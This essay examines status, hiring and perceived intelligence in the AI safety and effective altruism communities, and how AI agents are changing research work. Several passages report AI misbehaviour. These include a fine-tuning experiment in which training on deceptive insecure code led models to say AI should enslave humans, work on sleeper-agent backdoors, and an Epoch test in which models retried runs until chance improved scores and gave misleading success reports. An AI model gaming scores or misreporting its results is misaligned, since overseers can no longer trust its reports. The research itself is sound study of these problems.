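Most of the training programmes are for researchers. In early 2026 two organisations that were starting a residency for generalists (people who run projects and organisations) counted about 20 research fellowships and seven for everyone else. The seven would train around 300 people that year. They said that research jobs often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs might attract hundreds of applicants, of whom no more than five met the core requirements. The two organisations had a programme to promote, and their requirements included a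 strong commitment to the cause and a good knowledge of the field, which rule out most experienced managers from elsewhere.

Interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field, and with seven people who lead or recruit for its organisations, suggest how such applicants fail. Five of the recruiters described questions about values that actually tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended and whether they knew the vocabulary. One recruiter was told to look for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, without a definition of any of them. Another organisation learned more from work trials, in which candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly and someone with a less suitable background did very well.

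These accounts fit a status norm based on belonging as much as on intelligence. A candidate who uses the community's vocabulary will probably also seem cleverer to its members, so an interviewer may not notice which of the two they are judging.

### How research came to outrank other work

Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, argues that the fellowships create a ranking. Newcomers mostly see research programmes, so they treat a place on one as the mark of success. Those who get in gain contacts and proof of commitment, and later fill many of the management and policy jobs too. Someone at the 94th percentile for research ability may just miss a place, even though they might have been at the 99th percentile for work in government.

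Clay counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of which were for people who did not want to be researchers. Those three each accepted at most 2% of applicants, so some of the lowest acceptance rates in the field were at programmes that did not select for research talent.

A commenter with a lot of hiring experience disagreed about the ranking. If status was the right way to look at it, the commenter thought leadership and strategy probably ranked highest in AI safety, with policy expertise not far behind. Clay had imagined employers preferring a former MATS fellow to an experienced manager with a business degree. The commenter would also prefer the fellow, arguing that an organisation can teach a researcher to manage people but can't easily teach a manager enough to decide which research matters. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed, having taught mathematics to non-technical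 staff at an EA organisation until all of them dropped out. This reason for favouring researchers is practical and doesn't depend on admiring them, but it applies only to jobs that involve technical decisions.

Kidd traces the ranking to the communities' origins, since academics and individual technical workers founded most of them. He thinks their culture rewards "lone genius" contributions more than building organisations. Rationalists, he writes, prize "wizard power", such as making an original discovery, over "king power", such as raising an army of researchers. Researchers also tend to get better pay and easier access to the offices where grantmakers spend time. He says that without one workshop in the winter of 2021–22, he would probably have struggled to make the connections and "positive impressions" he needed to expand MATS.

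The number of people doing safety research grows by about 25% a year, according to Kidd. At that rate, the field would be six times larger in eight years. Kidd wants it to be 10 to 100 times larger by then, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year, so he thinks the field needs more founders. He admits that he is a founder himself and has less evidence than he would like.

Several commenters doubted that founders lack status. One said that founding an organisation already brings plenty of status once the organisation has some momentum. Others thought that founders of safety organisations need research experience because they must be able to tell whether the work is any good. A company that sells something useless loses its customers, but a safety charity lacks that feedback and can please its funders for years without making anyone safer.

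The experienced grant evaluator also rejected Kidd's view that the field can grow quickly and filter people later, arguing that applicants who don't get what they think they deserve may learn to imitate good candidates, which makes every signal less reliable for later applicants. Kidd answered that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower MATS's standards. But applicants can imitate good candidates without complaining, and recruiters elsewhere already report CVs that match the job description too closely to be genuine.

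### Recognition without academic review

Scientists in most fields use journals, conferences and degrees to decide whose work deserves attention, but alignment researchers have largely built their own system. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes how a researcher can train, find money and publish without leaving the community. Many researchers post their findings first on LessWrong. Adam Gleave, who founded the research organisation FAR.AI, says people have usually seen the big machine learning papers on Twitter before the conference.

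To join the more selective Alignment Forum, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, usually by posting good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment research is not enough. People without degrees can qualify, and they do so through actual work rather than signs of talent. But the existing members decide what counts as good work, so a newcomer who thinks they are all mistaken starts at a disadvantage.

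Personal acquaintance also matters in hiring. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen members for a new research team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take people he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. He was probably right that it takes less effort, and knowing how someone works is better evidence than a short interview. But hiring this way disadvantages able people who live far from Berkeley or London and have never met anyone in the field.

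Peer review would not necessarily be fairer, because overworked reviewers increasingly hand the job to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, also complains that it is slow, with even the fastest conferences taking about three months. But a reviewer who has never met the authors is less likely to be swayed by their reputation for brilliance. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked alignment researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

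## The move from theory to engineering and what it did to prestige

For most of its first two decades, the alignment field had little resembling an advanced AI system to study, so much of its work was mathematics and conceptual argument. Then large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, gave researchers something to experiment on, and the field needed engineers to run the experiments. This change is a rough test of the communities' status norm. If members admired theorists because the field needed them, engineers should have gained prestige as the work changed. Theorists should have kept the most prestige if members admired a certain kind of mind regardless of what it produced. But a lot of money and many newcomers arrived at the same time, so it is hard to tell what caused any change in prestige.

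### A problem for self-improving programs

From 2013, MIRI worked mainly on what it called agent foundations, the mathematics of how a program should reason and make decisions when it is part of the world it reasons about. One early problem came from Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI that improves its own design.

Suppose such a program acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. It designs a better version of itself that will follow the same rule, and needs to prove that switching on the new version is safe. It can't check the new version's actions one by one, because the new version is supposed to find plans that the old one would miss. It therefore needs a general principle:

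if my proof system can prove a statement, then the statement is true

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this system proves a statement, the statement is true" only for statements it can already prove. So an AI that rewrites itself can trust the new version's proof that a plan is safe only if it could have proved the same thing itself, which defeats the purpose of relying on the new version's proof. It can trust a successor with a weaker proof system, but that successor can trust only a still weaker one, and the AI would lose reasoning power with every rewrite.

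MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle. Working on it takes a good knowledge of mathematical logic, which few programmers have. Problems like it were the practical reason for wanting olympiad-level recruits. But somebody first had to notice that a theorem from 1955 was relevant to self-improving software, and contests don't test for that kind of insight.

In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), MIRI named two newer frameworks as its most interesting public work that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames drop the usual assumption of a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is for a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be wrong, since an AI is smaller than the world it is part of and can't hold a complete model of it. An infra-Bayesian reasoner works with a range of probabilities and chooses the action with the best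 worst case. Suppose a gamble pays £10 with a probability somewhere between 30% and 70%, and the alternative is a certain £4. In the worst case the gamble is worth only £3 on average, so the reasoner takes the £4. Someone who settled on 50% would value the gamble at £5 and accept it.

These ideas are clever, and MIRI pursued them because it thought researchers often get stuck by using "the wrong lenses". But few readers could follow the mathematics, so most had to judge the work by the reputation of whoever wrote it.

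### What MIRI said had failed

In 2017 MIRI began projects with "a much greater reliance on hands-on programming", as it put it in a review of that year, and it was hiring engineers well before GPT-3 appeared. The projects aimed to find a new basis for building AI that people could align, without using gradient descent. In gradient descent, which nearly all modern systems use, a computer repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. By MIRI's own account, then, the history is more complicated than people suggest when they say that its theory failed and engineers then took over.

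In December 2020 Soares wrote that this effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame their own execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. The work was also going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, and someone at MIRI later explained that the institute was cutting back only the projects it had begun in 2017 and was continuing with agent foundations. The programme that MIRI called a failure therefore relied more on engineering than the one it kept, though the engineering was of a very unusual kind.

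MIRI kept most of this research secret by default and said the work it did publish was unrepresentative. It still received about $6.4 million in 2020, more than two-thirds of it from Open Philanthropy. Large donors may have seen more than the public did, but much of this support must have rested on trust in MIRI's people. MIRI's leaders also said that losing faith in their own approach had not made them more hopeful about anyone else's. That is logical, since the failure of one approach doesn't make another any better. It also meant that they thought no more highly of engineers working on ordinary AI systems than before.

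MIRI changed course again in 2023. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. He thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and said it had made little of the necessary progress so far, "including at MIRI". The public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than he and his colleagues expected. One dissenter at MIRI still considered research the organization's greater advantage, and wanted more empirical staff and theoretical work that could support safety standards. The agent foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024.

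MIRI's reputation survived all this. One reader of the 2024 update called MIRI one of the "most prestigious" alignment organisations and admired its humility in changing course. Another wondered whether staff recruited for technical knowledge could do policy work. A third feared that MIRI would achieve little in politics and would discourage people from technical research.

According to the same update, Soares and Yudkowsky now believed that humanity should not attempt alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They wanted people to make humans more intelligent first, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter minds that resulted. Yudkowsky had wanted olympiad winners in 2009, had seen only one person who met his standard in 2022, and by 2024 thought no living human met it. At least for these two founders, years of disappointing research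 had strengthened the belief that the problem demands exceptional intelligence.

A reader objected that copying minds was many decades away and that breeding cleverer people would take a century or two. In autumn 2023, a poll of most MIRI researchers had found a median estimate of nine years until AGI. The plan therefore makes sense only if governments first stop AI development for a long time, which is what MIRI now campaigns for.

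### What an engineer does in alignment research

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions although it had been trained only to predict text. It might already have mild forms of some of the faults that researchers expected in future systems, so researchers could now look for these faults and test remedies.

An experiment from 2025 by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues shows what such work involves:

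1. Collect 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user.
2. Train a copy of a language model on them.
3. Ask the copy unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.
4. Use a second model to score thousands of answers.
5. Repeat everything with conversations in which the user asks for insecure code for a class.

The model retrained on the first set of examples gave alarming answers to some of the questions about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The model in the last step gave no such answers, although it had learned to write equally bad code. Apparently the deceit in the first set of examples had spread to the model's other behaviour. No theorist had derived this result beforehand, and it started a new line of research.

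Thinking of the fifth step took scientific insight. The other steps are largely a matter of preparing data, running software and debugging it. This team could use a company's ready-made service for retraining, but a lab that wants to change how it trains a large model from scratch needs far more software and has to keep it running on thousands of chips.

### The call for engineers in 2021

In late 2021 an Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum that a shortage of great engineers was holding back the company's safety work, more than any shortage of researchers. Several other safety organisations had told the employee that they had the same problem. Experiments now depended on custom software with hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to work with anything that large.

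The post suggested a simple two-part test. If you could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change to shared code) for a major machine learning library, or learn to do so within a month or two, the big safety labs wanted to interview you immediately. The second part asked for your thoughts on AI and the future, and required a nuanced answer.

The first half was a break with the past. A library's maintainers accept or reject a change after reading and testing it, and they need not have met the person who wrote it. Olympiads are also objective, but this tested the job itself. The question about the future made impressions matter again. One reader complained that it would select for people who can "sound impressively thoughtful", and that candidates would now rehearse their answers. The employee replied that the question was only for engineers to ask themselves.

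The employee also described an older ranking in many labs, where researchers make interesting prototypes and engineers clean them up. Engineers who dislike this apply for research posts, where employers judge them on their weaker skills. Anthropic drew no hard line between the two jobs, because even a first prototype now took serious engineering. In response, at least one reader with a software background who had been torn between the two careers began leaning towards engineering, because the shortage there seemed greater and the way in seemed easier.

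Others found the new standard as daunting as the old one. A self-taught programmer who had spent four frustrating years trying to enter the field described people in AI safety as saying openly that there was an emergency, but implying that only a "99th percentile programmer" living near San Francisco could help. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had just received about 500 applications for 30 places on a machine learning course. A self-described average engineer with more than five years' experience asked how to become the kind Anthropic wanted. The employee had meant to write a second post about that, but had found the subject much harder.

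The post is good evidence of what one company, Anthropic, needed, though it was also a job advertisement. It is weaker evidence about prestige, because employers can be desperate for people who aren't especially admired. Anthropic was also still looking for exceptional people, but with a different skill.

### Signs of who gained prestige

The clearest change is in what people work on. At the end of 2025, the consultancy Arb Research estimated in its yearly review of technical AI safety that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff were working on "iterative alignment" (training a model, seeing what it does wrong and training it again). MIRI's agent foundations team never had more than a small fraction of that number. Arb also classed most methods for training and controlling current models as at least partly engineering.

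That comparison is skewed in favor of the engineers. Companies pay for iterative alignment partly because it improves their products, so its size reflects commercial value as well as concern about safety. Arb's reviewers, who spent about two hours on each entry, also admit that they mostly capture work that is ready to be a paper, and early theoretical work often isn't.

Some well-known people stayed prominent as the field changed its methods. In 2020 Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris were both at MIRI. Five years later Arb listed Hubinger among the main names at Anthropic, and Shlegeris among those at Redwood who study how to get useful work safely from an AI that may be hostile. Two careers are too few to show whether these people were good at both kinds of work, as a believer in general intelligence would expect, or whether their reputations won them the jobs and collaborators they needed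 to succeed again.

Credit for papers has changed too. MIRI's best-known result, a 2016 paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, has five authors. Anthropic's 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", about models with hidden harmful behaviour, has 39. A long author list gives engineers formal credit they might not have had before, though readers tend to remember the first author.

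The only evidence about pay and about attention on LessWrong is people's impressions. Kidd's remark about the "lone genius" and the grant evaluator's indifference to extra machine learning skill suggest that long-standing members, at least, still admired theorists after the field stopped depending on them. Newcomers who learned about alignment from a company or a fellowship may well rank people differently, but nobody seems to have asked them.

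### The case for theory after the turn

Theorists remained part of the field. The first ILIAD conference brought more than 100 of them to Berkeley in 2024, and another followed in 2025. Several groups now combine mathematics with experiments. Timaeus, for example, uses a branch of geometry to predict how a model's internal structure changes during training, and checks the predictions on real language models. Its theorists are easier to judge than MIRI's were, because others can see when their predictions fail.

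Their best argument is that experiments can miss the behaviour that matters most. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one request in a billion. Researchers who test it on a million requests have about a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault. If the public sends the model a billion requests a day, it will misbehave about once a day. The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's old organisation, has been trying to estimate the probability of such rare events from a model's internal structure. More testing helps, but no practical amount of it would replace such a method.

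Iterative alignment also depends on assumptions that many theorists doubt. Arb lists several, including that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice and that training will not give models hidden goals of their own. Engineers can test these assumptions on today's models, but somebody still has to explain why the results should hold for much more capable ones. Wentworth made a similar complaint when he accused the field of choosing problems because they were easy to work on. Neither argument shows that theory requires geniuses, or that the theorists people admire are on the right track.

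### Research by AI systems

By late 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems and doing a growing share of the engineering. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. Its research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every day they worked themselves. One team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few people came.

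The company published newer figures in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without help completed the following shares of the tasks that researchers gave them:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
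| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the rise may come from researchers learning to hand over more suitable tasks, rather than from better agents. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that delivers a model's answers to users. In response to a hypothetical question, the median researcher was willing to lose 40% of the team's headcount to keep their agents.

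Agents did much worse when they also had to produce the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly by copying older methods, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports gave a misleading impression of success.

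The comparison was demanding for the models because Epoch chose a human method that had worked and left out the people who tried other ideas that year and failed. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have found nothing. But newer models that already knew the human method still could not fully match it, so models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch also tried six models on its staff's everyday tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These limits may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is becoming harder to measure.

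### Which human abilities are still scarce

Many people at AI companies think the scarce ability is now judgement about what to study. OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. It expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of researchers' effort. Suppose judgement takes a share *s* of a researcher's time and agents make everything else *k* times faster. Then:

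speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

If judgement takes 20% of a researcher's time and agents do the rest ten times faster, research goes about 3.6 times faster and judgement takes up 71% of the researcher's day. However fast the agents were, research could not go more than five times faster. Differences in judgement between researchers would then matter far more than they used to.

One LessWrong writer took this view to its conclusion, arguing that progress at an AI company depends on the understanding of the few senior people who choose its large experiments, and that no AI short of AGI could replace them or improve the ideas they receive. This applies the old belief in a few exceptional minds to companies. But scientists already ask AI for ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists, who usually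 asked the AI to refine their own specific research questions but often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction. Liao, Shan and Chatterji all have ties to OpenAI, which sells the product. People at AI companies are probably also tempted to ask AI what to investigate.

A different view is that managing agents is the new skill. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. A manager of agents has to divide up the work, notice when an agent has gone wrong and distrust a good-looking report. If agents complete 35% of tasks of this length unaided and report all of them as successes, a manager who believes the reports will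 build on about two failures for every success. Careful, patient people may do this work better than brilliant people who find checking dull.

The third candidate is deep theory. A theorist who can state a conjecture exactly may now get a proof from an AI system and have a computer check it. This makes choosing the right definitions more valuable relative to the talent that olympiads measure, solving hard problems set by others, which loses value. In the case of the Löbian obstacle, an AI could easily prove Löb's theorem, but somebody would still have to judge whether "provably safe" means what people want it to mean, which a proof checker can't do. It is not obvious that a person could develop such judgement without years of doing the mathematics by hand.

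These three views have different consequences for prestige. People can judge someone's skill at managing agents from the results within weeks. Good taste in research questions may take years to show, and a deep theory of alignment may not face a decisive test until it is too late. If those last two abilities are the ones that remain scarce, people will again be tempted to give status to whoever sounds most intelligent. The pull request that the Anthropic employee proposed as a test in 2021 no longer helps much, because an agent can write one.

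## What newcomers report about not feeling smart enough

Some newcomers to effective altruism and AI safety have written that they never felt unintelligent until they joined. These accounts are self-selected, because people who fit in easily have little reason to write about it, and people who leave because they feel out of place rarely explain why. The accounts give a good idea of what triggers the feeling, but not of how common it is.

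### First-person accounts

In 2022 someone who had been involved in effective altruism for nearly a year asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether average people had a place in the movement. The writer had a sociology degree from a mid-ranking university and an ordinary job, and thought the movement wanted people with "super hard degrees at Oxford or Harvard". The writer had never really felt "not smart enough" before, but now found much of the forum impossible to understand. They guessed that the movement was losing many people this way, but said they had no statistics.

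Joining any highly selected group can make people feel that they aren't smart enough. Suppose members' IQs average 125 with a standard deviation of 13, which is plausible for LessWrong readers. Someone with an IQ of 115 scores higher than 84% of the general population but only 22% of the members. That person could be used to being one of the smartest people in most groups and now be one of the least smart, even if everyone treats them kindly.

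The most popular answer came from Luke Muehlhauser, who had once planned MIRI's team of "superhero mathematicians", and it mainly addressed the writer's worry about credentials. Another reader said the answer was encouraging only to people who didn't know who he was. Muehlhauser had written a report of more than 100 pages on consciousness, which the reader considered possibly the best resource on the subject. The reader thought he was sincerely modest and did see a gap between himself and even cleverer members, which made the situation "even more intimidating".

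In another reply, someone pointed out that most effective altruists had not gone to famous universities, and listed several admired members who had dropped out, including Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Someone then noted that one of the supposed dropouts had graduated, and added that she was "absurdly smart". These examples show that a person can do well in the movement without a degree, but they are less comforting to someone who worries about intelligence, since everyone on the list is known for being smart.

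The claim about universities was right. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* reports that 20% of respondents had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 20 universities. That is still a very large share, since in 2015 the ten leading American universities had places for fewer than 60,000 undergraduates, under half a percent of all undergraduates in the country. The original writer was glad to hear the figure anyway and wished more people knew it. They also decided they had worried too much about not understanding highly complex posts, since many other members didn't understand them either.

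Even people trying to help can use language that makes newcomers feel less intelligent. One such commenter used the phrase "second moment of a distribution", and a reader politely suggested "variance" as a more familiar word. The commenter agreed and admitted that they had perhaps been trying to show that they belonged, because technical language makes people sound clever and others reward it. Someone else in the discussion said they were accepted easily because they "speak fluent mathematics", while friends with higher IQs struggled to fit in. If that is typical, some newcomers who feel unintelligent are just unfamiliar with how members talk.

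Rejection makes the feeling worse. Another member had failed to get either career advice from 80,000 Hours or a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, and felt inadequate beside the "clearly brilliant" people at a 2022 conference. Someone who replied compared what members see of each other to the ten best pictures a photographer publishes out of 1,000. They also described a well-known organisation that would hire a generalist only with several years of leadership experience at an effective altruist organisation. Perhaps a handful of people in the world could meet that standard, so rejection by such an employer is almost no evidence about an applicant's intelligence.

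People who succeed report the same feelings. In 80,000 Hours' *My experience with imposter syndrome*, Luisa Rodriguez recalls passing several work tests and an interview with the chief executive to win an internship at GiveWell, then telling herself that her CV had misled them. When she later published a well-received series on nuclear war, she thought criticism of some mistakes confirmed her doubts. In *Concerns arising at EAGx Virtual around imposter syndrome*, a data scientist at a company that digitises clinics in Rwanda describes starting to doubt whether even this job did enough good. The writer blames constant comparison with accomplished people and the pressure to do the most good possible. That pressure can also make people feel inadequate, but it has little to do with intelligence.

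### What surveys have asked

The movement surveys its members regularly, but none of its main surveys seems to have asked directly whether people feel intelligent enough. The closest question came in 2019, when 1,756 people chose any number of items from a list of barriers to becoming more involved. About 30% chose "not enough job opportunities that seemed like a good fit for me", and between 23% and 26% chose "too hard to get an EA job" (two reports give different figures). 30% said they had no close friends in the movement.

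People who planned to work at an effective altruist charity were more likely than everyone else to choose "too hard to get an EA job" (36% compared with 20%). But a person could choose that answer because of strong competition, a lack of experience or living in the wrong country, rather than because they felt they weren't smart enough.

In 2020 the survey asked what, if anything, people disliked about effective altruism. About a quarter of the sample (540 people) answered, and elitism was one of the most common complaints. One of the survey's analysts later reread the comments about "high standards" and found that 75% did not seem to be about how members regarded other people. Many respondents said that effective altruists did not look down on anyone, but they still felt bad because the movement asked so much of them or because everyone else in it seemed so talented. So a friendlier tone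 would help some people but would not stop them from comparing themselves with other members.

Most members seem content. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) reports that 84.1% of respondents expected to be involved in three years. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* reports that most respondents to the same survey said involvement had a neutral or good effect on their mental health, but warns that people who leave after bad experiences are probably under-represented. Surveys about mental health have the opposite bias. For example, the survey behind *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* was meant for members who were struggling, though its advertisements did not make this clear at first.

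The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page on *Imposter syndrome* says the feeling can be "particularly pronounced" in the movement. That may be true, but nobody seems to have given members a standard questionnaire on impostor feelings and compared their scores with those of, say, doctoral students.

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a 2024 survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. The survey covered about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, and about 125 alignment researchers with funding. AE Studio recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible participant. Respondents gave their own view of "the single quality that renders a person most effective/impactful", then predicted the community's view. The effective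 altruists overestimated how much others valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much others valued hard work, collaboration and people skills.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) gives the same factor of 2.5 for the alignment researchers. The combined report gives that factor for the effective altruists and describes a weaker effect among the researchers, so the figure for researchers should probably be lower.

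AE Studio's explanation is that members consider intelligence necessary but not sufficient, and wrongly think other members consider it sufficient. If so, newcomers are measuring themselves against a standard that few people hold, and publishing the result should help them. But respondents may have given a more respectable answer about themselves and a franker one about others, in which case the predictions are closer to how members behave. Asking for a single quality makes it harder to tell which explanation is right, because someone who thinks everyone around them is already clever enough might name hard work and still look down on anyone less clever.

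In a comment on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone who works on the movement's main survey said the post's finding about which causes members favour was overstated, because larger and broader samples had given a different result. The finding about intelligence might also change in a broader sample. AE Studio also found that both groups were more prone to negative emotions than the general population, so some of them would probably doubt themselves in any demanding field.

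In June 2025, the forum user Yi-Yang tried to measure such feelings directly. *What's your experience with elitism in EA?* (Yi-Yang, 2025) described experiences in 13 areas and asked readers to click "agree" or "disagree". In one description, headed "I feel invisible and inadequate in EA", an imaginary speaker wishes to be smarter, struggles to contribute to discussions, and envies people whose hobbies include ultramarathons. Yi-Yang wrote it as a summary of feelings that members might have. Because it combines several feelings, someone could agree with it because they envy other people's grants, without doubting their own intelligence. Yi-Yang also warned that the survey would attract people with strong feelings about elitism. One reader suggested that many people who feel judged are mostly judging themselves, but the survey had no item to detect this.

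### Scott Alexander's advice

Scott Alexander has written two essays for readers who worry about their intelligence. The first, *The Parable Of The Talents* (2015), answers a reader who felt like "pond scum" in "a culture that prizes intelligence above everything else". Alexander replies that fixed ability should free people from guilt.

Alexander writes that people who sympathise with the poor, the depressed or the overweight usually say these conditions are largely outside a person's control. But when the subject is intelligence, the same people insist that anyone can succeed by trying hard enough. He thinks this is cruel, because it implies that everyone who fails to become a great scientist is lazy. He won school prizes in English with almost no work, and scraped a C– in calculus after what he calls a "herculean effort". He didn't think he deserved the praise for English or the blame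 for calculus.

The argument about aptitude matters more in a community whose members feel responsible for saving the world. Alexander had tried biology research and was bad at it. He reasoned that if aptitude does not exist, he is partly to blame for all the deaths that a faster cure for ageing would prevent. If it does exist, he can do the work he is good at and give some of his income to people better suited to research.

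This is a convincing argument against guilt, and it holds even if intelligence isn't genetic, since nobody chooses their upbringing either. It is much less help to someone who wants to do research and fears they can't. Alexander opens the essay by saying that eminent scientists in some fields have average IQs of around 150 to 160. He doesn't dispute ranking people by intelligence but asks them to stop basing their self-worth on it, which is hard to do alone if everyone around them respects people according to their intelligence. Another problem, raised by a commenter, is that most results depend on both ability and effort, so people who attribute everything to ability have less reason to try.

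Alexander also tried to console his readers with statistics from his survey. Nobody had reported a below-average IQ, and even a reader at the 1st percentile of his audience was at the 85th percentile of the general population. But he later thought readers overstated their scores by 10 to 15 points, and subtracting those points would put the same reader between the 51st and 64th percentiles. His other consolation, that a few more IQ points would only give readers someone else to envy, is more convincing. He feels inadequate next to Scott Aaronson, who is in awe of Terence Tao.

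By 2017 he was getting letters from people in despair over a test result. In *Against Individual IQ Worries* (2017) he told them that IQ is useful for research on groups but much less so for judging oneself, for two reasons:

1. Individual scores are often wrong. Official studies put the typical error at about 5 points, but Alexander kept hearing of much larger ones. Only three people in his surveys had reported both an IQ of 100 or less and an SAT score, and all three SAT scores implied an IQ in the 120s. Scores also change with age. In a study of 87,498 Scottish children, IQ at 11 correlated with adult IQ at 0.66.
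2. Even a correct score predicts little about one person. IQ correlates with socioeconomic status at about 0.2 to 0.3, much like parents' status does, and with skill at chess at 0.24.

The second reason is the stronger one, and it agrees with the long-term studies, in which most high achievers did not have extreme scores. The first is less reassuring than it looks. *IQ scores what are they good for* (2017), a reply on a personal blog, points out that a person can combine several test results to reduce the noise. If each test has a typical error of 5 points and the errors are independent, the average of *n* tests has a typical error of:

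5 / √*n*

Four tests would reduce it to 2.5 points, so someone who has done badly on several good tests can't attribute those results entirely to chance.

The first commenter on Alexander's essay wrote that it came far "too late", because his earlier writing had already damaged the self-image of many readers, including the commenter. Another thought that people tend to treat any correlation as either zero or perfect. Alexander had spent years persuading readers that the correlation between IQ and success wasn't zero, and some of them had apparently concluded that IQ decides everything.

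In *Also against individual IQ worries*, Aaronson supported Alexander with his own score. At four, he scored about 106 on an official test, partly because he said he might not call for help if a neighbour's house was on fire, depending on how much he liked the neighbour. He completed a doctorate at 22 and became a tenured professor at MIT. In the comments, he joked that his SAT result would put his IQ at 150 to 170. His story shows that a test can be badly wrong about a child, but it offers little to a reader whose score is accurate.

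Aaronson's practical advice is better. He said that anyone who wants to know whether they can succeed as a physicist should start studying physics and see how it goes. He guessed that an IQ score would then add almost no information.

### Advice on finding a place

In 2019 Ryan Carey and Tegan McCaslin published a plan for people whose applications to effective altruist organisations kept failing. They called it SHOW, after its four strategies:

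| Strategy | What a person does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Get Skilled | Takes a degree or job outside the movement | People can learn much of what employers want |
| Get Humble | Assists someone more senior | The top people produce an outsized share of the results |
| Get Outside | Works where the movement has few people, such as defence | Good opportunities exist beyond the movement's own organisations |
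| Get Weird | Takes up a problem that fewer than ten people work on | The person can choose well with little evidence |

Only "Get Humble" depends on believing that a few people are exceptional. Carey and McCaslin say that helping a top performer will often achieve more than independent work, though it may hurt a person's pride. They also say that assistants learn quickly, a reason that does not depend on ranking anyone. Carey, who had trained as a doctor, says he learned much faster as a research assistant at MIRI than in a machine learning laboratory. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each received hundreds of applications a year for research posts, but only about one-thirtieth as many requests to work as an assistant.

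Some advice for people who fear they aren't smart enough offers them little beyond serving researchers. The LessWrong post *What can people not smart/technical/”competent” enough for AI research/AI risk work* suggests finding leading researchers a personal chef, monitoring their health, comforting them when they feel low, and mentoring young geniuses. It also says that a good sense of what matters can make up for 1.5 standard deviations of intelligence, or about 22 IQ points. But most of its suggestions treat other people's time as valuable mainly when it saves a researcher's. One commenter recommended operations, communication, web design and policy, which are valuable in their own right.

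Other writers have argued that newcomers overestimate the standard for contributing. One LessWrong post recommends humility, careful listening, useful feedback and emotional support, which it says can partly make up for less intelligence. It adds that some minimum level of intelligence is necessary, but that readers needn't worry much because people on LessWrong "tend to be quite smart anyway". This offers little reassurance to readers who doubt that they are as smart as everyone else there.

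A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues against the idea that AI safety needs geniuses. Its author, who has worked in the field, says that some organisations and coaches give too much weight to "genius" without defining it. They may judge it from a conversation, where nerves or an unfamiliar way of speaking can make an able person seem dull. The author would rather look for persistence, honesty, curiosity and the ability to work with others, and argues that most progress comes from many small contributions.

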